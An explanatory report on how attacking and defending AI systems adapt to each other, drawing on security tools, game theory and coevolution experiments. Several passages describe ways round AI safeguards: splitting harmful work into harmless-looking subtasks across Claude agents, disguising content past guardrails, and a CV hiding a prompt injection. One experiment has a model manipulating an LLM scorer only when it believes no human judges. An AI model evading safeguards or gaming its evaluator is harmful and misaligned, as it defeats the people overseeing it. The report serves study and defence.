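# How attacking and defending AI systems change each other's behaviour

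## What attacker and defender AI systems are, and how they adapt

An attacker system is an AI system that tries to break into, mislead or disable a target. A criminal may run one, a company may use one to test its own network, or a training process may use one as an opponent. A defender system detects, blocks or investigates attacks, or repairs the damage they do. Most current systems of both kinds connect a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text one fragment at a time, to tools such as a command line or log search. An LLM-based security tool is a deployed product or agent of this kind that does security work.

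In co-adaptation, each side changes its behaviour in response to changes in the other. Studying it takes at least two systems, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. This omission has begun to matter, as Anderson found in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that three of the most prominent AI safety incidents of the year to August 2026 involved several agents acting together. In one of them, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

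### Defensive work

Monitoring software in a large organisation raises more alerts than analysts can read closely, and many are false alarms. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, part of its Defender product, starts when an alert appears, gathers evidence and gives a verdict with its reasons. It closes false alarms by itself and leaves real attacks open for a human analyst. The agent began with emails that staff report as phishing, and a preview version also handles some cloud and identity alerts. Google sells a similar agent. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that it has handled over 5 million alerts, taking about 60 seconds for each, compared with the 30 minutes a person typically needs. These are Google's own figures, published without an error rate.

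Some attacks never raise an alert, so defenders also search old logs for traces of intruders. Google has an agent for this too, in preview.

The best public evidence is on patching. Google DeepMind (2025) contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the six months it spent building its patching agent, CodeMender. The pace has since risen a good deal. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Opus 4.7 model helped business customers patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of the tool Claude Security. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of whether such patches are correct, using ten combinations of model and agent software on 63 crashes. The crashes came from flaws that the organisers of a US government competition had planted in real open-source code. The best combinations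 correctly fixed about 45 of the 63, up from 33 for a 2025 agent. But about a fifth of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. Some enlarged a memory buffer but left the faulty calculation that had overrun it. The researchers caught these errors only by reading all 630 patches by hand.

Other defender systems protect the language models themselves. A guardrail is a filter or trained refusal that stops a model from accepting or producing certain content, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past the guardrail. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a two-stage guardrail at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses very little compute checks every exchange, and one that uses more examines those that look suspicious. The guardrail flagged 0.05% of real traffic when run silently, compared with the 0.38%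 that Anthropic researchers had reported for the previous generation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found no single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

### Offensive work

Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system so that its owner can fix what the tester finds. An automated tester plans a step, runs a tool, reads the result and plans again. By May 2026 the models behind these testers had become good at the work. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had then released only to selected organisations, was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

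Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic and about 50 partners used the same model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and an intruder could exploit such flaws as readily as an owner could repair them. Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by late May, the maintainers had patched 75, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) argues that the shared skills do not inherently favour either side but can widen an old asymmetry, in which an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must stop every attack, keep the business running and obey regulations.

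Attackers have since used AI systems in real intrusions. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign. Anderson recounts that the group got past Anthropic's safeguards by having Claude divide the work into subtasks that looked harmless, then giving them to other Claude agents.

A defender that uses an LLM also gives attackers a new target, because the LLM reads material that attackers can write. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. He attributes the weakness to LLMs enforcing no boundary between instructions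 and data, since to the model both are just text to continue. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats protecting agents and using agents for security as two halves of one arms race.

### Three channels of adaptation

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. A security tool adds rules, stored notes and software around the model. Attackers and defenders can therefore adapt by changing the weights, the input text, or the surrounding rules, notes and software. These changes differ in how fast they can be made, how long they last and who has to approve them.

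Within a single encounter, a system adapts through what its model reads. In Team Atlanta's test, each agent had up to three attempts at a patch. If the code failed to compile or the crash came back, the agent received the error output and tried again. The model stayed the same between attempts, but it had more information by the third than it had on the first. An attacking agent uses a refused login or a blocked connection in the same way. The adaptation is lost when the session ends unless a person or a program saves it.

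Detection rules, patches, standing prompts and memory can change between encounters, even when the model does not. Ramsey and Chakravarty describe how Google's detection-writing agent tested the company's defences against a recent supply-chain attack on Axios, a software package. The agent generated artificial logs of the attack and ran the existing rules over them. The rules caught the middle of the attack but missed the initial entry and the final outgoing connection. Staff then used the agent's findings to write rules for the gaps. Microsoft's triage agent stores written lessons in its memory. An analyst who disagrees with a verdict explains why in plain language, previews the lesson the agent draws from the explanation, and saves it. The agent then uses the lesson as evidence when similar alerts arrive. A patch also changes what the attacker and defender have to work with.

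The remaining way these systems adapt is training, which changes their weights. In Li and Zhu's example, defenders train a malware detector, attackers generate variants it misses, the defenders retrain it, and the attackers look for variants that the new version misses. Li and Zhu regard this cycle as built into any defence that learns from data. Guardrails have also been through a round of it. Cunningham and colleagues found that they could defeat Anthropic's earlier filters, which judged prompts and replies separately, by splitting up or disguising the harmful content. A replacement classifier that read each reply together with its prompt had 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 test queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older filters. The new rate is about half the old one, but the counts are so small that the difference could be chance. The team then trained a two-stage version that needs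 less computation. Testers in its bounty programme found no strategy that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A deployed language model normally keeps the same weights until its vendor releases a new version, so an LLM-based security tool may face thousands of attacks with the same model. Most of its adaptation happens within sessions, through changes to its rules and memory, and through people, who can play a large part. Microsoft's agent, for example, stores an analyst's correction to a verdict in memory only if the analyst asks it to, and at present only for email and collaboration alerts. An administrator can also reject the feedback. These checks keep the agent from learning bad lessons, but they also mean that it adapts only as fast as someone works through a queue. Because changes to memory and rules can alter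 a tool's behaviour even when its weights stay the same, a test carried out in January describes the tool with the memory and rules it had then.

### Strategies and opponents

In game theory, a strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and a best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. For example, a network might have two entrances and a defender who can watch only one. If the attacker always uses the north entrance, the defender's best response is to watch it, and the attacker's best response to that is to use the south entrance. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this example, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the entrances are equally valuable, the equilibrium is for each side to choose between them at random with equal probability.

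Self-play and coevolution are two ways of producing strategies by computer. In self-play, developers train a system against itself or earlier versions of itself, as Google DeepMind did with the Go program AlphaGo. In coevolution, a computer searches over two or more populations of candidates and keeps the members of each that do best against the other populations. Attackers and defenders that evolve this way each face a changing set of opponents.

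An equilibrium is a resting point, and two adapting systems are not guaranteed to reach one. Hammond and colleagues therefore prefer to treat strategies as quantities that change over time according to each side's learning rule.

### What counts as novel behaviour

Behaviour in a pair of systems is novel if neither system showed it when tested alone and their designers had not listed it as possible. In ordinary use, "novel" covers three different situations, which need different tests.

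Sometimes a behaviour is new only to the designers. For example, the disguised content that got past Anthropic's older filters exploited a weakness that had always been there. A tester with the right idea could have found it using only the filters.

A behaviour can also lie outside the tested range. Hammond and colleagues mention a negotiating agent whose developers trained it against too narrow a set of bargaining styles, and which becomes badly overconfident when it meets a different one. The developers may have known that the range was narrow. The remedy is to test against as wide a range of opponents as people can think of.

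Some behaviours arise only when an attacker and a defender interact. Suppose a defender system locks any account with a suspicious login, and an attacker system moves to another account whenever a lock stops it. The engineers test the defender on a recording of last month's attacks, and it correctly locks six accounts. They test the attacker on a copy of the network with no defender, and it breaks into one account and stays there. On the live network, each lock sends the attacker to another account, which the defender then locks, and by evening none of the staff can log in. More recordings would not have revealed the problem, because the defender had already passed its test on this kind of lock, and a recorded attack doesn't change in response to the defender. Someone who knew how each system responds to every possible input could predict the result, but tests only sample those responses.

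Hammond and colleagues claim that groups of AI agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". They call behaviour emergent when a system of interacting parts shows it but no part does on its own, and they distinguish this from mere accumulation. The distinction can be hard to draw, as in an experiment they report by Jones and colleagues (2024). It combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that had lost its safeguards, and gave each the subtasks it would do. When asked to produce vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Hammond and colleagues class this as accumulation, but a tester who examined the two models separately could still miss what they can do together.

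Another experiment comes closer to an attacker facing a defender. Researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on documents that mentioned prompt injection, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When the model was told that another LLM would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and it got scores of 1,000 on a scale with a maximum of 10. When it was told that humans would score them, it never tried, so a test with only human scorers would have missed the behaviour.

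Hammond and colleagues describe their discussion of emergence in the strict sense as speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The part of the claim about goals also fits opponents poorly, because an attacker and a defender share no aim that would help predict what they do together. The part about capabilities and effects applies to them more easily. Anderson argues that incidents such as the GTG-1002 campaign have since confirmed the warning, but the agents in those incidents were working together, and even there some of the effect may come from quantity rather than coordination. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated groups of agents found about as many software flaws as agents working separately, after adjusting for how much text each had processed. Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack,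 where a group can do more before the defenders respond.

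## Why two learners in conflict may never settle

In the two-entrance example, the equilibrium was for each side to choose either entrance with equal probability. A slightly less even example shows how to calculate an equilibrium and why an attacker and a defender who are both learning may not reach it.

### A game with two assets

An attacker can strike asset A, worth 3, or asset B, worth 1. The defender can watch only one of them. If the attacker strikes the unwatched asset, it gains that asset's value. Otherwise it gains nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

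| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender watches A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender watches B | 3 | 0 |

As with the two entrances, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side has to randomise. Security teams randomise patrols and firewall rules to avoid being predictable (Zhu, 2025, *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*).

Suppose the defender watches A with probability p. Striking A earns the attacker 3(1 − p) on average, and striking B earns p. If one earned more than the other, the attacker would choose it every time, so the defender does best by making them equal. Solving 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4, and the attacker earns 3/4 either way. If the defender watched A two thirds of the time, an attacker who always struck A would average 1 per round, and if the defender watched A four fifths of the time, an attacker who always struck B would average 0.8.

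The same reasoning gives the attacker's strategy. If the attacker strikes A with probability q, the defender loses 1 − q by watching A and 3q by watching B, and these are equal at q = 1/4. At equilibrium, the defender watches A three quarters of the time, the attacker strikes A one quarter of the time, and the attacker earns 3/4 per round, which is the value of the game. The attacker mostly strikes B, the less valuable asset, because the defender's attention makes A a poorer target than its value alone would suggest.

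A defender who knows the payoffs can set p to 3/4 and lose at most 3/4 per round on average, whatever the attacker does. Learning is useful when the defender doesn't know the payoffs, or hopes to lose less than 3/4 against a particular attacker.

### What happens when both sides learn

Suppose each side keeps nudging its probability in the direction that would improve its own result against the opponent's current probability. This is gradient learning, the method developers use to train neural networks. The attacker's average payoff is 3q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. Writing p as 3/4 + u and q as 1/4 + v turns this into 3/4 − 4uv, and setting x = −2u and y = 2v gives 3/4 + xy. Near its equilibrium, the two-asset game is therefore a contest over the product xy, which the defender chooses x to make small and the attacker chooses y to make large. The equilibrium is at x = 0, y = 0.

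The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both sides take a step of size h at the same moment, the defender moves from x to x − hy and the attacker from y to y + hx. The new squared distance from equilibrium is

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = x² − 2hxy + h²y² + y² + 2hxy + h²x² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

The terms in xy cancel, so every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, that factor is 1.01, so over 100 steps the squared distance grows by a factor of about 2.70 and the distance by a factor of about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel et al., 2018) gives this derivation as a simple model of a real training problem, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

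In the two-asset game, suppose the attacker starts at equilibrium and the defender starts by watching A 80% of the time, which is slightly too often. B is now the better target, so the attacker shifts towards B. The defender follows, which leaves A exposed, and the attacker shifts back. With h = 0.1, each loop takes about 63 steps and is wider than the one before. After about 330 steps, the attacker's probability of striking A reaches zero and can't go any lower, so the formula stops applying.

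The outcome depends on whether the two sides move at once or take turns. Gidel and colleagues also found that when they take turns, so that the attacker responds to the defender's new position, their distance from the equilibrium stays within fixed bounds and play circles it without closing in. Defenders who ship a fix and attackers who then look for a way round it are closer to taking turns than to moving at once, so steady circling probably describes them better. Whether automated reactions escalate also depends on whether each exchange multiplies a disturbance by more or less than one.

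### Cycling and chaos

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) showed that the circling extends well beyond gradient learning, to a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". A player using one of these rules favours the actions that would have earned the most so far, but a penalty usually discourages it from committing to one action too soon. The family includes gradient learning and multiplicative weights, which makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its accumulated payoff.

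Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both sides use all their actions, as in the two-asset game. It assumes that learning is continuous, with no separate steps. Then almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different rules from the family. The proof uses a quantity that stays constant during learning, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, so play can't drift inwards to the equilibrium.

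If some actions are not part of the equilibrium, the learners eventually drop them and cycle among the rest. Suppose there is also an asset C, worth 0.5. Striking it would earn less than the 3/4 available elsewhere, so the attacker eventually stops striking it, the defender stops watching it, and both keep cycling between A and B. These learners converge only in games with a single equilibrium in which each side makes one fixed choice.

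A cycle can be regular enough to forecast, but play can also be chaotic, which means that a tiny difference in the starting point soon produces a very different path. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found chaos in simulations of rock, paper, scissors whose players learned by reinforcement, again in continuous time. When ties scored zero, as in the ordinary game, every path was regular. When a tie gave one player 0.25 and took 0.25 from the other, three of the five starting points with reported measurements led to chaos, and at 0.5 four did. On the most chaotic path at 0.25, a small difference doubled about every 14 units of the model's time. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could tell beforehand which kind a given start would produce. Chaos is compatible with the theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, because play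 can keep returning to its starting point at irregular intervals.

Adding players makes it more likely that learners will never settle. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) showed that even ordinary rock, paper, scissors becomes chaotic for some starting points when three learners play one another. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions, and found that the range of settings in which learning converged shrank towards nothing as players were added. A company's network may have several attackers and several defensive tools, so it resembles these games more than a two-player game.

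Sato and colleagues relied on simulation, but Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that multiplicative weights can be chaotic when run in discrete steps. They tracked the volume of a small region of starting points. In continuous time the volume stays the same, but with steps of size ε it grows at each step by a factor of at least 1 plus a constant times ε², much like the 1 + h² above. Two nearly identical starts can therefore separate exponentially fast. The theorem requires small steps, a game in which at least one side's best action depends on the opponent, and play in which every action keeps some minimum probability. It also holds for slowly shrinking steps and for players who use different rules.

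The result is weaker than the word "chaos" suggests. The volume is measured in the players' accumulated payoffs, from which they compute their probabilities. Those totals can change only by a limited amount per step, so the region can't keep growing exponentially, and some paths must reach the edge, where one player has almost stopped using an action. Growth in volume magnifies any error in measuring where the players started, and an outside observer of an attacker and a defender would measure that with large errors. But growth alone doesn't rule out a forecast. In the xy game, the area of a patch of starting points also grows by a factor of 1 + h² per step, yet a formula gives the exact position at any time.

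*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) found that human players cycle too. Volunteers played the game repeatedly in a laboratory with randomly chosen partners, and the group's choices cycled persistently, although equilibrium theory predicts no cycles.

### When learning does settle

Two learners' average payoffs can settle even if their play never does. In simulations by Sato and colleagues, every path of play earned the equilibrium payoff on average, although payoffs in single rounds deviated further from it than they would have at equilibrium.

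However, a defender that watches each asset for the right share of the time can still be exploited if its schedule is predictable. Suppose it watches A the correct three quarters of the time by repeating a cycle of three weeks on A and one on B. An attacker who spots the pattern can strike B for three weeks and A in the fourth, earning 1.5 per round, twice the value of the game. Against those same strikes, the defender would have lost only 0.75 per round by watching either asset throughout. A player's regret is how much better it would have done with its best fixed action, which here is 0.75 per round.

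Learning rules whose average regret shrinks to zero avoid this problem. When both sides use them in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that in continuous time, the average regret of every rule in the family they studied falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, no matter what the opponent does. The defender's long-run average loss therefore can't exceed the value of the game, even while its strategy keeps cycling.

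When learners update in separate steps, even their average play can move away from equilibrium, as Gidel and colleagues found in the xy game with simultaneous steps. But x and y can grow without limit in that game, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. With that restriction, Bailey and Piliouras proved in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) that the average regret of gradient learning shrinks to zero in games with two actions per player, such as the two-asset game. This holds even with a fixed step size, and even though the play itself moves away from equilibrium.

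#### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, is the oldest method with a guarantee. In each round, a player looks at how often its opponent has used each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any zero-sum game the players' overall frequencies approach equilibrium.

Suppose both sides in the two-asset game start with A and choose A whenever two actions look equally good. After the first round, the attacker has seen the defender watch only A, so it strikes B for the next six rounds. The defender watches A for the first five rounds, then switches to B. After 35 rounds, the defender has watched A 74% of the time and the attacker has struck it 20% of the time, fairly close to the equilibrium figures of 75% and 25%. But both players approach those figures through longer and longer runs of the same choice,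 and the attacker's second run on B lasts 22 rounds.

Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved how fast this happens for a class of games that includes the two-asset game, provided that players break ties by a fixed rule. After t rounds, the total that the two sides could gain by each switching to a best response against the other's record is at most proportional to 1/√t. Making this bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the same rate holds in every zero-sum game.

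Fictitious play can converge very slowly. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten actions a side in which the gap to equilibrium shrinks no faster than t to the power −1/3. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that there is no limit to how slow it can get. One of their games has 76 actions a side and an exponent of −1/8, so a tenfold improvement takes about a hundred million times as many rounds. These games were designed to be slow, and learners may converge faster in ordinary security problems, but convergence this slow is of no use to a defender.

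#### Correcting the steps themselves

Other methods make the current strategies converge, not only their averages. In the xy game, each side can first calculate where a simultaneous step would take them both, then make its real move using the slopes there. Gidel and colleagues showed that this multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − h² + h⁴ per step. With h = 0.1, the distance falls to about 61% of its starting value in 100 steps, whereas plain gradient steps would increase it to 164%.

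"Optimistic" methods get a similar effect with less computation by using the previous slope to predict the next one. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them. With optimistic gradient learning, the gap for the current strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/√t in any two-player zero-sum game. Optimistic multiplicative weights has equally good averages, but its current strategies can take arbitrarily long to converge because it does not forget the past quickly enough.

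Random mistakes can also help learners settle. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, added them to several models of learning and found that they sometimes suppressed chaos and led the players to equilibrium. In other settings, the models with mistakes still cycled or became chaotic.

Developers of large systems borrow from fictitious play by training against a mixture of past opponents instead of only the latest one. DeepMind used a version called prioritized fictitious self-play for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft. Under this kind of training, a strategy that beats the newest opponent but loses to an older one gains less, which removes much of the reward for cycling. Researchers who evolved programs to fight in the computer game Core War measured a fall in cycling. Robinson's theorem does not automatically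 apply to neural networks, because they find only approximate best responses.

Most of these guarantees also assume that both sides follow the prescribed rule. That is reasonable when one developer trains both systems, but a criminal can use a different rule. Fictitious play is particularly easy to exploit because its choices follow mechanically from the record. An attacker who knows that the defender uses it can work out which asset the defender will watch next and strike the other one every time. The regret guarantee is more useful in a real conflict because it holds against any opponent, but it limits only average losses and may take many rounds to do so. It offers little protection to a defender who must not lose A even once.

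### Unpredictable is not the same as new

Cycles and chaos change the order and proportions of known actions. In the two-asset game, the attacker still only ever strikes A or B. A designer may be unable to predict what the attacker will do in round 500, but can list everything it might do and knows that the loss in any round will not exceed 3.

The cycling itself comes closer to counting as novel behaviour, because a test of one system would never show it. Either learner, tested alone against a fixed opponent, would settle on a best response. But a designer who knows the theorems can list cycling as a possible behaviour before running anything, and in that case it doesn't meet the other half of the definition.

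New strategies can appear only if the set of actions is open, as it is in real networks. Zhu points out that the actions available to each side change as people discover vulnerabilities and update defences. Suppose the attacker discovers a third asset, worth 2, that the defender has not listed. The attacker can then earn 2 per round by striking it every time, compared with the old value of 3/4. Once the defender adds the asset to its list, the equilibrium value becomes 1.2. The defender now watches A 60% of the time and the new asset 40%, and both sides ignore B. The guarantee that the defender calculated for the original game was correct, but it covered only the actions in that game. The convergence theorems are limited in the same way because they assume a fixed set of actions.

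### Do language models play as the theory predicts?

The learners in these theorems follow exact update rules. A language model choosing moves from a written description may behave differently. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) using FAIRGAME, a software framework for running games between LLM agents. They chose two games that security researchers often use as models, wrote the instructions in five languages, told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, and ran each version ten times.

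In the zero-sum game, one agent won if both made the same choice, and the other won if they differed. At equilibrium, each agent chooses at random with equal probability, and neither comes out ahead over many games. The models did not play this way. When both agents had been told they were cooperative, they tended to make different choices, so the same agent kept losing, even though players in a zero-sum game cannot both gain by cooperating. Some models chose almost identically in all ten runs of one version but erratically in another. Changing the language alone could completely change the choice.

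The other game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents mostly betrayed each other, as simple theory predicts, with large exceptions depending on language and assigned personality. A model's consistency also varied by game. GPT-4o was the most sensitive to language in the zero-sum game but among the least sensitive in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

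The predictability is the worrying finding for security. An attacker who knew which model a defender used, and in what language, could try the game out privately and learn which action the defender tends to choose. Against an opponent who is randomising, though, choosing the same action every time is not a mistake, since both actions then do equally well on average.

The experiment is weak evidence about deployed tools. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the paper is inconsistent about which ones it tested. Its methods section lists a Gemini model, while its results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instructions never described the agents as attackers or defenders, and they allowed only a choice as output, with no written reasoning. The agents also played the zero-sum game only once per run, with no history to learn from, so the results can't show whether language models would circle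 the equilibrium as the mathematical learners do.

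## How competition produces strategies nobody planned

An attacker or defender on a real network can combine simple actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, in more ways than anyone could list. Whether a combination is worth using depends on what the opponent is doing, so competition can lead to strategies that nobody planned. When one side finds something that works, it changes the problem the other side has to solve. A strategy that was useless before may now succeed, so training or selection favours it, and its success changes the first side's problem in turn. After several rounds, both sides may be using strategies that would have earned no reward at the start. A search with a fixed objective never rewards those strategies, because the situation that makes them useful never arises.

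For competition to produce unplanned strategies, each side must gain from the other's losses. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers evolved the written rules of a team of LLM agents, Red, which shared a simulated world with another team, Blue. At first they scored Red only on its own results, and over 30 generations Red got better at gathering resources for its own projects but never developed adversarial behaviour. The dynamics changed when they scored Red on its lead over Blue.

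### Sorting networks and hard tests

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, gave an early demonstration using sorting networks. A sorting network puts a list in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which checks the items in two set positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. For lists of 16 items, the record had fallen from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 63, then 62, then 60 in 1969.

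Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 sorting networks. In each generation, his program scored them on how many random test lists they sorted correctly, discarded the worse half and bred from the rest. The best network that sorted every list correctly used 65 comparisons. The population tended to settle early on a few designs and then stop improving, partly because almost every network soon passed almost every test, so the scores no longer separated good designs from slightly better ones.

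Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and the set scored a point for every list that the neighbouring network failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, tests that exposed its flaw multiplied and the design became rarer. These runs showed no sign of getting stuck after tens of thousands of generations, and they produced a network with 61 comparisons, one more than the record low.

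Hillis started every network with 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs shared, so evolution did not have to find them. He also tried changing the tests without evolving them, but reported no results for those runs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from tests adapting to the networks and how much came from the tests simply changing.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used self-play to train both sides in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a space with walls, boxes and two ramps. They could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them.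 The seekers' scores were the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Using the boxes or ramps did not directly affect either team's score.

The agents went through six stages:

| Games played so far | Side that changed | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
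| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to get over the shelter wall |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

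Each strategy was useful because of what the other side had already learned. A seeker had no use for a ramp while the hiders were in the open, and locking the ramps wasted the hiders' preparation time until seekers started using them. Seekers trained only against hiders that ran away would have gained nothing from learning to use ramps.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, so box riding surprised them. It worked because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grab it and move with it. This had been possible from the start, and a tester could have found it without any competition. But a seeker had no reason to ride a box until the hiders had built shelters and locked away the ramps. Box riding therefore meets both parts of the definition of novel behaviour, because a seeker tested alone would have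 had no use for it and the designers had not listed it.

For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with no opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward depended only on where the boxes were, which amounts to telling them what to explore, but much less when it depended on the whole scene.

Fewer than six stages appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game. They thought that this environment would probably produce no more than six, because the number of useful strategies in it was limited. Learning a counter-strategy did not always raise a team's score. The hiders' average score kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

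Newer systems go through the early stages far faster. *AgentGarten* (2026), a study from MirroS, repeated the game with agents built on pretrained models. After each round, the agents wrote down what they had learned in a playbook for the next round's agents. The agents were building shelters and using ramps within a handful of games. But the models' training data already covered what ramps and shelters are for, and it may have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. Their speed is therefore better evidence that they can apply known ideas quickly than that they can invent new ones, though known strategies can still do damage.

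### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI, describes the experiment closest to computer security. The Red Queen is a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running just to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the idea that species must keep evolving to keep up with their rivals.

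Core War is a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and the computer runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. Code and data are stored in the same form, so a warrior can rewrite itself or its opponents. To destroy an opponent, a warrior writes a halting instruction where the opponent will run it, which stops the process that runs it. Warriors can also split into several processes, called threads, and an opponent has to stop all of them. Human players have invented tactics such as scattering halting instructions through the memory ("bombing"), copying their own program, and scanning for the enemy before striking.

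#### The algorithm

The method starts with one program, w₀, and adds another in each round. In round t it searches for

wₜ = arg max over w of E[Fitness(w; {w₀, …, wₜ₋₁})]

This is the program with the highest average fitness in battles against all the previous winners, where E stands for the average over random starting positions. The previous winners do not change. For a battle between N programs lasting T steps, the fitness of program i is

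Fitness(i) = Σ over steps τ of (N/T) × Aᵢ(τ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(τ)

where Aᵢ(τ) is 1 if program i is still running at step τ and 0 if it is not. In other words, the surviving programs share N/T points equally at each step. Suppose there are two programs and one destroys the other exactly halfway through. Each earns 0.5 in the first half, then the survivor earns 1 in the second, so the final scores are 1.5 and 0.5. If both last to the end, each scores 1. A program therefore does best by surviving and by destroying its opponents early.

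Most evolutionary searches make random changes, but a random change to a program in Redcode, the assembly-like language of Core War, usually breaks the program. Kumar and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, make the changes. They gave it a short Redcode manual and asked it either to write a new program or to improve an existing one. Simulated battles determined which programs survived, and the model did not see the results.

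Within each round, the search sorted programs into a grid by how many threads they created and how much memory they used, and kept the best program in each cell. This preserved unusual programs that were not yet strong but might lead to something better. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

#### One opponent or many

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 programs written by people. Of these human programs, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved program, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs on average, so evolving against a fixed opponent had produced specialists. Selection had still achieved a good deal, since a program that the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average.

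The researchers then ran many rounds from each of 96 different starting programs and tested the winners against 317 human-written programs that were not used in training. The average share of these programs that a winner beat or tied rose over the rounds, even when each new program trained only against the previous winner. One of the strongest programs beat 80% of the human-written programs and beat or tied about 85%. Another combined copying and bombing.

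Training against the full history of opponents produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors loops among three programs than training against only the latest winner.

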